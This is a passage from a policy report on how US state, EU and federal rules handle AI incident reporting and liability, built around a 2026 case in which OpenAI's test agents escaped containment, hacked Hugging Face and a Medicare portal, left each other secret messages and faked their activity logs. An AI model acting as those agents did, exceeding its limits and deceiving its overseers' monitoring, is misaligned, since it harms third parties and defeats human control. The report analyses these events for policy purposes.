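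3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The report can be very short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists few required contents beyond the date and nature of the incident. A developer does not have to explain why its safeguards failed.

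Lawmakers narrowed the bill late in its passage. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but, as Fischer and Presta point out, use essentially the same definition of an incident. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's law is also the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier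 AI* (July 2026).

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Must anyone investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophe; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation | No |
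| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Civil penalties | Not each incident, but annual outside audits begin in 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office may, but the law requires no independent investigation |
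| US federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions that get past the operator's limits, with or without outside harm | None that binds | Affected parties, federal agencies and the public | None | The agencies ask developers to analyze the causes themselves |

A federal standard could eventually take the place of California's reporting rule without new state legislation. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then comply with the state rule by following the federal one.

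### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the hearing in an article about the law's origins.

Most of Snow's conclusion follows easily from the statute. The first and third categories don't apply because nobody is known to have been hurt, and the second doesn't apply because the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, so the third category would fairly clearly have covered the attack without the words "causing death or bodily injury".

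The fourth category is harder to rule out. The research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, not falsify logs. SB 53 makes that exception only in the category on deception, although Mission Local described all of the law's reporting duties as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

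The remaining question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the law provides no way to measure. Agents able to take over much of a company's network in half a day arguably showed such an increase, though agents looking for test answers were arguably a long way from causing mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His office still defended a narrow reading in September, when a spokesperson said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

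Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. Wiener is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed that the attack increased that risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

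New York's and Illinois's laws would probably give the same result, because their definitions are so similar. Their shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI report the attack sooner, since the company disclosed it publicly the day after realizing that its agents were responsible.

The deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare breach. OpenAI had documented that breach by August 12. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on August 15 and a 15-day limit on August 27, both well before the company told Australia. But that breach also injured nobody, so it would have been just as hard to fit within the definition. Any report under SB 53 would have gone to California's emergency officials, and the law does not require a developer to tell the organization that its agent broke into.

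It is difficult to check whether developers comply with SB 53 at all, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). When other developers' lawyers decide what to disclose voluntarily, they are likely to notice that California sued over an attack that, according to its own emergency officials, OpenAI never had to report.

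### Why OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the AI Act required this. Developers of such models must report "serious incidents", but the Act defines these by a list of results, and Fischer and Presta write that the attack arguably led to none of them. It killed or injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The listed result that fits best is probably "serious harm to property", since the agents took private code and keys, but it is debatable whether stolen data counts as harm to property.

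OpenAI might have had a second argument for not reporting. The AI Act generally exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased prototype did most of the hacking. But the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which weakens the argument.

OpenAI still had good reasons to notify. The Commission's non-binding guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report and allows five days for a first report. Because the company had already admitted the attack in public, relying on a narrow reading of the Act would have had little benefit and would have annoyed a regulator that can impose large fines.

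The AI Office found OpenAI's account insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Under the European rules, OpenAI sent a report to a regulator and the regulator asked for more, which did not happen under California's rules. This happened even though the European definition may not cover the incident. The episode could also discourage the next company from reporting, since OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident, and an investigation followed when it did.

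### What the federal agencies asked for in October

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, instead issued voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on October 16. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (National Institute of Standards and Technology, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. A rule written only for developers might not cover that lab.

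The agencies based the practices on what they call a control incident, in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that get past their operator's explicit or implicit limits. The incident doesn't have to involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. An agent making an unauthorized payment or moving machinery without approval could count. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

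Four days later, the NSA (2026) described the term more narrowly in its own announcement, as covering actions "with real-world impacts". A company following that wording might not report an agent that took over an internal server and went no further. The joint document is the better guide because it expressly includes such cases.

The Hugging Face attack easily fits the joint definition, because OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software only inside the test. Several earlier events probably fit too, including the agents' use of other people's Hugging Face accounts in May and their takeover of the package service. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover on July 5, six days before agents broke into Hugging Face. If the practices had existed then and OpenAI had followed them promptly, the government could have had a warning before the attack.

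Much of the document covers preparation. The agencies advise companies to give AI agents only the access they need and to limit their internet use to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. They also advise restricting communication between agents and replacing test infrastructure after each use. These measures would have addressed the two main weaknesses in OpenAI's setup, the package service's internet connection and the agents' message board. The agencies tell companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. They also recommend drills, a scale for rating the severity of incidents, and a way for outsiders to report incidents.

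**Detection** means watching for unexpected activity and checking that the monitoring works. The agencies warned companies against relying solely on other AI systems to watch their agents (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This would be a large change, since METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI for this work because of the volume of data. People cannot read it all, so the advice probably means combining AI monitors with technical barriers and having people review the most worrying alerts. Even that would not be enough without a rule about what happens after an alert, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed.

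**Containment** includes saving evidence and shutting down the agents. Companies should decide in advance when to stop a test. Before restarting one, they should verify that the containment works and tell their executives about the risks, and the executives should take part in the decision. A proper check of the containment might have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet after the company resumed its tests in July. Involving executives would have helped only if someone had told them about the message board.

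**Notification** covers affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies treat these as separate practices, which improves on SB 53 and the AI Act, neither of which requires a developer to tell the victim. Services Australia, for example, needed to know about the flaw in its Medicare portal much sooner than any regulator did.

**Review** involves reconstructing what the agents did and finding the root cause. Hoefer adds that companies should keep tamper-resistant logs and write a report on what they learned. The faked logs at OpenAI show that tampering is a practical concern.

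The practices are still only advice, and developers can ignore any of them without penalty. They are also unfinished. The agencies tell each company to work out its own severity scores and list severity scoring as an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, mentions other plans to update NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and to clarify who is responsible for what when one company trains a model and another uses it.

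### GovAI's proposals

The think tank GovAI examined the gaps in these rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026. The brief begins by noting that, although several jurisdictions had reporting laws, the public had learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, victims and the AI companies' own announcements.

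Kara's first two proposals would widen the duty to report. One would add near misses, and the other would make sure that the rules cover what models do during training, testing and a company's internal use. The EU clearly needs the second, because its rules exempt work on models before release. In California, the requirement of death or injury is the bigger obstacle, because SB 53 already provides for some incidents arising from internal use and requires developers to identify them in their reports.

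Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. The METR and Redwood investigation is the best argument for both. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their findings were still useful, but an investigator with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's permission to examine those subjects.

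Another proposal is for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. This would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. It would help less against criminals, who have a strong reason to remove identifying marks.

Under the remaining proposals, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure they reported, someone would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would learn from it. Kara also suggests piloting safe harbors, which would shield companies from specified penalties if they reported early and candidly. This protection fits awkwardly with mandatory reporting, because companies aren't normally rewarded for doing what the law already requires. It makes more sense for near misses, which a company could easily keep to itself.

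### Would a wide definition flood the agencies?

Fischer and Presta ask what companies should have to report, since companies now largely decide this themselves. Google, for example, disclosed Gemini's three intrusions nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The usual objection to a wide definition of what must be reported is that agencies would miss serious reports among the many trivial ones.

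This worry is reasonable, because tens of thousands of episodes were reportedly under review in September. Most may have been trivial, but Johnson reported that many researchers at the leading AI companies thought hundreds or thousands of escapes might have occurred over the summer.

Reporting rules have produced unnecessary reports before. Britain began applying the EU's 72-hour rule on personal-data breaches in May 2018. That September, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the country's data regulator, said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week, roughly a third of them from organizations that turned out not to need to report. Those calls wasted a lot of effort, but they were a minority, and staff could resolve them in a conversation.

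There would also be fewer AI reports than misbehaving agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, but the federal definition treats an occurrence involving "one or more" agents as a single incident. Even 30,000 reports might be manageable, since reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 7,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly four people. The greater danger is that a report about a hospital would sit unread for months among thousands about blocked web pages.

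Agencies could reduce that danger by setting different deadlines for different kinds of reports. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting requirements to the public purposes they serve. If the purpose is to protect victims, a developer should report quickly whenever its agent enters someone else's system without permission, even if no one has been harmed. That rule would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Gemini's three intrusions. If the purpose is to learn how agents get past controls, developers can report near misses in periodic summaries. California could adapt an existing channel for these summaries, since SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

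The objection is strongest against an open-ended duty to report near misses. The federal definition includes anything that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An agent that tries a blocked website, fails and goes back to its task might qualify, and agents may do this many times a day. To be safe, some lawyers would report every attempt, while others would decide that none counted. A common severity scale would settle many of these cases, but as of October the agencies had postponed it.

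## The meeting of November 12, 2026

The task force met at the White House on Thursday, November 12, 2026, four weeks into the 120 days it had to decide how the government should handle AI. The meeting was closed, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from two press reports, each based on a source inside the administration. The reports agree on the date and one topic of discussion, but differ on whom officials wanted to protect from legal trouble.

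### The two accounts

Reuters relied on a statement from an administration spokesperson. Its short article, which The Express Tribune carried the next day, covers reporting by AI developers and by operators of critical infrastructure. Eastland, writing for Bloomberg, relied on an administration official who discussed the closed meeting on condition of anonymity. Her story covers more subjects, including the advice to agencies about liability. She credits the news site Semafor with reporting the meeting first. Semafor had also been first to report the October charter meeting, because the administration gave Gold the announcement early.

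Both sources worked for the administration, so their accounts don't independently confirm each other. Neither report mentions any disagreement among the officials, but a spokesperson would have had little reason to mention it.

Some later summaries get basic facts wrong. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* dates the meeting to November 14 and says the advice on liability was officially launched that day. November 14 was a Saturday, and the same article elsewhere says the meeting was on a Thursday. The claim of an official launch is the more serious mistake, because it could lead a company to report an incident expecting protection that no agency is known to have promised.

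### Who attended

Bloomberg's story names seven officials who took part. The Chinese financial site JRJ republished the story in translation, including the names and what most of the officials discussed.

| Official | Office | Subject discussed, according to Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; chairs the task force | The accord and shared industry standards |
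| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Incident reports by AI developers |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Protecting infrastructure and government systems |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | None given |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Model testing; protecting infrastructure and government systems |
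| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Model testing |
| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of commerce | Model testing |

All four leaders of the task force therefore attended. Ferguson's agency had raised the threat of legal action against AI companies only weeks earlier. His presence means that at least one enforcement agency probably heard the advice on liability directly, although neither report shows that he agreed with it.

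Neither account names anyone from CISA or its parent department, Homeland Security. Geller had written about CISA's absence from the task force ten days before, but that absence is harder to explain at a meeting about getting banks and power companies to report attacks. The named attendees also include no one from the Treasury, which houses Gold Eagle, or from the bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose penalties a bank has most reason to fear. Some of these agencies may have sent staff whom neither account names. Eastland writes that officials "advised agencies" to change their approach, but doesn't say which agencies or whether their representatives attended.

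### The agenda

Reporting standards for AI developers are the only subject that clearly appears in both accounts. According to the administration's statement, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. The official told Bloomberg that Michael was working on these reporting rules with the AI companies.

In October, Michael's job had been to build a system to give the government early warnings. Such a system needs standards so that developers know which incidents to report and how soon. The companies' involvement helps because they know what their monitoring tools can detect, but it also lets them argue for a narrow definition of an incident. If the standards are strict enough, they could replace California's reporting rule. Neither account gives a draft, a deadline or a definition.

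The officials also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose details of vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to Reuters. The Reuters report opens with AI-powered cyberattacks, but its description of these options is not limited to them. A wider scope would make sense, because a hospital that finds an intruder in its network often cannot tell whether an AI agent was involved. Legal protection that depended on AI involvement would be of little use to the hospital on the first day.

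Including vulnerabilities also matters. A power company might discover that its control system had been open to the internet for a year, with no sign that anyone had got in. The 2022 reporting law would not require a report even once in force, because it does not cover near misses. The company would be volunteering evidence of its own carelessness, and its lawyers would want to know what it got in return. The 2015 sharing law offers something in return, but it was due to expire on December 11.

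EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) pointed out that Reuters named banking, energy and emergency services as sectors of concern but identified no AI-powered attack on any of them. The officials may therefore have been preparing for attacks that had not yet happened. But the lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because the meeting was about attacks that go unreported.

The official told Eastland that task force officials had urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Regulatory liability means exposure to fines, orders or other action by a government agency, not to private lawsuits or criminal charges. The officials argued that older standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

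Eastland called this a turnaround from October, when the task force told developers that reporting was not optional and threatened unspecified consequences. The tone had changed, but neither account suggests that the officials withdrew the October demand. The two positions are compatible, since an agency could be lenient with a developer that reports promptly and still punish one that hides an incident.

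Clayton said that more companies could join the accord and that he was still working with its signers on shared industry standards. It is unclear how these standards relate to the ones Michael was writing. If they are separate, a developer could face two sets of reporting rules, one from the Pentagon and one from a group chaired by the director of national intelligence. On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

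**Testing before release.** Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios discussed the voluntary testing of AI models under the June order. According to JRJ's translation, the NSA and CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, carry out the tests together. The order never mentioned the center, so it seems to have kept a larger role in practice than the order guaranteed. Four days before the meeting, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on PBS News, raised doubts about the center's independence from the White House. Neither account of the meeting indicates whether anyone brought this up in front of Lutnick, whose department includes the center.

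Kupor and Cairncross described work on protecting government systems and infrastructure from AI-powered attacks. Cairncross's office coordinates federal cyber policy. Kupor was a less obvious person to discuss this work, but his agency, the Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people, many of them from background checks for security clearances. Neither account describes any new measures. Better defenses also would not by themselves lead private companies to report attacks.

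### Protection for victims, for AI companies, or for both

The accounts differ most on which companies need reassurance about legal protection. The administration's statement refers to infrastructure operators, which are normally the victims of an attack, while Bloomberg's story refers to AI companies, whose own agents may have carried out the attack.

| Subject | Administration's statement, in Reuters' report | Unnamed official, in Eastland's story |
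|---|---|---|
| Who should report more | Infrastructure operators and AI developers | AI companies |
| What would encourage them | For operators, freedom from fear of legal consequences | Limits on regulatory liability |
| How far the idea had got | Officials discussed options | Officials advised agencies to act |
| How long it would last | Not given | 12 months, possibly longer |

These can reasonably be treated as two proposals, because one was a discussion of options and the other was advice to do something specific for a stated period. "Legal consequences" is also broader than "regulatory liability", because it could include lawsuits by customers, which federal agencies do not control. The task force had divided its work in a similar way. EconoTimes reports that Clayton described three subcommittees formed in October: one for coordinating with infrastructure operators, one for incident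 reporting and response, and one for law enforcement.

Constantin also found two separate ideas in the Reuters statement, though slightly different ones: Michael's standards for developers and legal protection for operators. Her article does not discuss the advice on liability, so it doesn't show whether that advice also covered operators.

The advice may also have been meant for companies other than AI developers. Eastland writes that the purpose was to get AI companies to report, but her summary of what officials told agencies is more general. It refers to regulatory action after "cyber episodes" and to a chilling effect on information sharing, which are familiar complaints from banks and utilities. Most of the agencies that have standards for punishing companies after a cyberattack wrote them for businesses like these. Few federal agencies regulate AI developers, so advice meant only for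 developers would have given most agencies little to change. The statement and the official may have emphasized different beneficiaries of the same policy.

The difference would matter if, for example, a developer's agent broke into the control system of a water utility that had never changed a default password. If the policy covered only AI companies, the developer would have some protection from regulators when it reported the break-in, but the utility would have none when it admitted to the password. The utility would then have more to fear from reporting than the developer. Officials would probably not want that result, which is another reason to suspect that they also had operators in mind.

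Still, the evidence supports only suspicion. The reports establish that officials discussed legal protection for operators and recommended limits on regulatory liability to encourage AI companies. Officials most likely wanted to encourage both groups and may have considered one remedy for both. But the reports do not establish that the 12 months applied to operators, and a bank's lawyer would have been reckless to assume so.

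### What the administration did not publish

The administration has not released a text of the recommendation. There is no public record of a vote, and neither account mentions one. There is also no public order telling agencies to follow the advice. Eastland's story uses the verbs "recommended", "advised" and "urged", which all describe advice that an agency could decline. When Trump announced the task force's leaders, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no authority of its own to do more than advise.

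Without a text, a company can't tell which incidents are "critical", how quickly it must report them, or to whom. It also can't tell whether the 12 months began on the day of the meeting or will begin when an agency adopts the policy. It is also unclear whether incidents from before the meeting qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic had many of those, and a developer still searching its summer records would want to know this first.

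Holding the discussion in private made some sense, because officials may speak more freely about weaknesses in government networks when reporters are absent, and agencies need room to object to a plan before it becomes policy. But a promise of leniency can change a company's behavior only if the company knows about it and can rely on it, which is difficult for its lawyers to do when the source is a remark from an unnamed official.

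The day after the meeting, EconoTimes described it as a discussion of possible approaches that produced no rule or new legal protection. It also noted that Reuters had given no date for another meeting or a decision.

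## The recommendation to limit liability for companies that report

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for the AI industry in September 2026, two months before the task force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report cyberattacks. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling Congress that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate".

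### From lawsuits to leniency

By October, this view was the administration's main answer to calls for new AI rules. Eastland called liability a "cornerstone" of the administration's approach to AI safety. Days after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised the threat of legal action over unsafe AI products. On October 9, the task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report incidents and repair the harm.

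Making developers pay for the damage their agents do gives them a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to work out how to build a secure test environment. But liability works as a safety policy only if harm comes to light, because nobody can sue over a break-in they don't know about. It therefore also gives companies a reason to hide harm. Services Australia learned that an agent had entered its Medicare portal only because OpenAI wrote to it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it might never have faced a claim.

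The November recommendation to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer was meant to encourage companies to disclose attacks. Eastland reported that officials argued the older standards for punishing companies might be outdated and discourage disclosure.

According to a second account, a *Media Monitor* digest of a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), the task force wanted at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The digest describes the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven attacks. It adds that the task force called for less duplicative reporting rules and stronger protection of infrastructure operators from punitive action. These details make it more likely that officials meant to cover victims as well as AI developers. But the digest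 is a summary of a summary, so it is not a sound basis for a company's decision to report.

The digest also suggests that "outdated" meant AI has made attacks harder to defend against. A regulator might once have treated a company as careless for leaving a known flaw unpatched for a month. If attackers can now exploit a flaw before a patch exists, even a careful company may suffer a breach, and a fine would punish it for bad luck. That is a good reason to revise the standards but a weaker one to suspend penalties generally, because many intruders still get in through a default password or a missing second login step, and faster attackers make those lapses less excusable.

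### How an agency could carry it out

The task force can't suspend penalties itself, so each agency would have to choose a legal method for doing so. Suppose a hospital chain finds that an AI agent has copied patient records through a server it should have patched months ago. The Department of Health and Human Services can fine hospitals for poor security under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The protection the chain could rely on would depend on the method the department chose.

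The simplest way to limit liability is **enforcement discretion**, in which the department reads the hospital's report and decides not to pursue a fine. The department needs no new authority to do this, and courts seldom interfere. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, though it left open whether they can when an agency abandons its duties altogether. But the hospital learns of this leniency only after it has reported, and the department can treat the next hospital differently.

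A **policy statement** tells companies in advance how the agency intends to use its discretion. In March 2020, for example, the health department announced that it would not penalize doctors who in good faith saw patients over ordinary video apps that might not meet the privacy rules. The policy lasted until May 2023, and the department then gave doctors another 90 days to comply. An agency can issue such a statement in days, without asking for public comment, and can withdraw it just as fast. This method best fits what officials seem to have had in mind, because it suits a temporary policy and gives companies the policy in writing.

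In a **no-action letter**, an agency's staff tell one company that they will not recommend action against it if the facts are as the company has described them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used such letters for decades. The letters normally bind neither the agency's leaders nor the courts, and anyone whose facts differ takes some risk in relying on them. They are also meant mostly for planned actions. A group of banks could ask for a letter before starting to exchange attack logs, but the hospital would have to disclose its unpatched server in its request, before it knew whether disclosure was safe.

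Agencies can also offer reduced penalties, either by publishing a discount for companies that report early or by agreeing to a smaller sum in a settlement. An agency can withdraw a published discount as easily as any other policy. A signed settlement normally binds the agency, but it comes at the end of the case, long after the company has decided whether to report. Congress can make reductions more reliable by statute. Since 2021, a statute has required the health department, when it sets a fine, to consider whether a hospital had followed recognized security practices for the previous 12 months, but a hospital gets no credit under it merely for reporting.

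A formal rule offers the most protection. The agency proposes it, takes comments and publishes a final version, which it must then follow, even under a later administration, until it goes through a similar process to change it. But rulemaking often takes more than a year, so a 12-month policy could be due to expire before the rule was finished. An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, though courts read that exception narrowly.

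Whatever the method, the wording of the time limit matters more than its length. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil fine. If the policy only barred them from acting for 12 months, an agency could accept the hospital's report in month three and use it against the hospital in month thirteen. Under a useful policy, an incident reported during the 12 months would stay protected after they end. Even then, the five years for an incident in late 2026 would run well past January 2029, when the next president takes office, and courts rarely hold the government to informal assurances. A company that relied on published guidance would still have a decent argument against a penalty.

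Companies also had recent reason to doubt that federal AI policy would remain stable. *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes "a bit of whiplash" in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model and reversed the decision 18 days later.

### What such a policy could reach

An agency can give up only its own powers, but much of what a company fears after a breach comes from people whom neither the task force nor the agencies control.

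| Exposure | Could the policy reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fines from federal regulators | Yes | The agency decides whether to seek them |
| FTC action over unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | The FTC chooses its cases |
| SEC enforcement over late or misleading disclosure | Yes | The SEC chooses its cases |
| Deadlines set by an agency's own rule, such as the banks' 36 hours | Yes | The agency can decline to penalize lateness at once, but must amend the rule to remove the duty |
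| Duties fixed by federal statute, such as telling patients about a breach within 60 days | Only the penalty | The duty remains until Congress changes it |
| Federal prosecution | Not through regulators | The Justice Department would need a policy of its own |
| State attorneys general and state reporting laws | No | States enforce their own laws, and some federal ones |
| Lawsuits by customers or by the owner of a system that an agent entered | No | The claims belong to the people harmed |
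| Shareholder suits | Almost never | Investors can sue even if the SEC does nothing |
| Foreign regulators, such as the EU's AI Office | No | They apply their own law |

The shareholder entry includes the word "almost" because the SEC's 2023 disclosure rule shields a company from one kind of securities-fraud claim if all it did was fail to file the required notice on time. The SEC could create this protection because its power to write the disclosure rules includes some power to define what counts as breaking them. Doing so required a formal rule, and the protection does not cover a company that made misleading statements about its security.

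Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, including a federal fine of $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its shareholders won another $149 million, so the fine was about a seventh of the total. Federal agencies also helped negotiate the consumer fund, so federal leniency might have reduced that part too, but states and customers would have pressed for money in any case.

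FTC leniency would be of limited value to AI developers because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It instead seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and can ask for fines if the company breaks it. Leniency could spare a developer those years of supervision, but a state might sue before the FTC decides whether to act. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack four days after the task force met.

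A lenient agency could even leave a company worse off. Once the hospital has sent a federal agency a frank account, patients' lawyers may try to obtain it, and state officials may ask for a copy. The 2022 reporting law restricts the use of reports made to CISA, but another agency's promise not to impose fines would not restrict how its reports are used. Congress could add such a restriction. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to extend the safeguards in the 2015 sharing law. Courts must apply those safeguards regardless of how lenient the agencies are.

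### Who is liable when nobody ordered the attack

The value of leniency to an AI developer depends on what it could otherwise be punished for, and American law is unsettled on that. The Hugging Face case is hard because, as OpenAI's set of policy proposals *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states, nobody instructed the agents to target that company.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, as when a person breaks into a server on purpose. An agent that breaks into a server is not a person, and the engineers who started it wanted it to solve test problems. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law".

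A prosecutor might answer that a company legally intends the result if it knows its agents keep breaking out and runs them again anyway. That argument would be weak for the first breakout and grow stronger with each later one. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering the July takeover of its package service, but the people who handled that incident apparently did not understand what the agents had been doing, which makes intent difficult to prove.

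The same statute lets victims sue for some losses but expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design. Hugging Face would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused its losses as a result. The June alert and the restart in July would support its claim. Weil's "no one" therefore seems too strong for a case like this, at least outside criminal law.

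A negligence claim would also face obstacles. Many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses without injury or property damage, and most of Hugging Face's losses were probably staff time and the cost of replacing keys. Nobody has established what reasonable care means for a company testing an agent that can hack. Product liability can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but it fits poorly because OpenAI had never sold the prototype that did most of the damage.

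A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case.

Liability is harder to assign when one company makes the model and another uses it. Suppose an airline tells an agent to find out why a supplier's parts are late, and the agent guesses a password and reads the supplier's private orders. The airline chose the task and gave the agent internet access, but the developer trained a model that guesses passwords. Each can plausibly blame the other, and a contract between them would not bind the supplier. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility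 for what they instruct the models to do.

There are few precedents. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling covers a company's responsibility for its own chatbot on its own website, in one Canadian province, which is a very different situation from an agent breaking into a third party's servers.

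Experts disagree in large part because they are looking at different parts of this law. Bessent and David Sacks, who think existing liability law is enough, can point out that negligence law has adapted to cars, drugs and elevators without a new statute for each. Weil is thinking of cases where no human did anything legally wrongful. Both views can be right, and courts may take years to find out how many incidents fit each one. *Media Monitor* reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer had promised, by the end of November, an overview of the laws and rules that apply to American AI developers.

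### The bills of October

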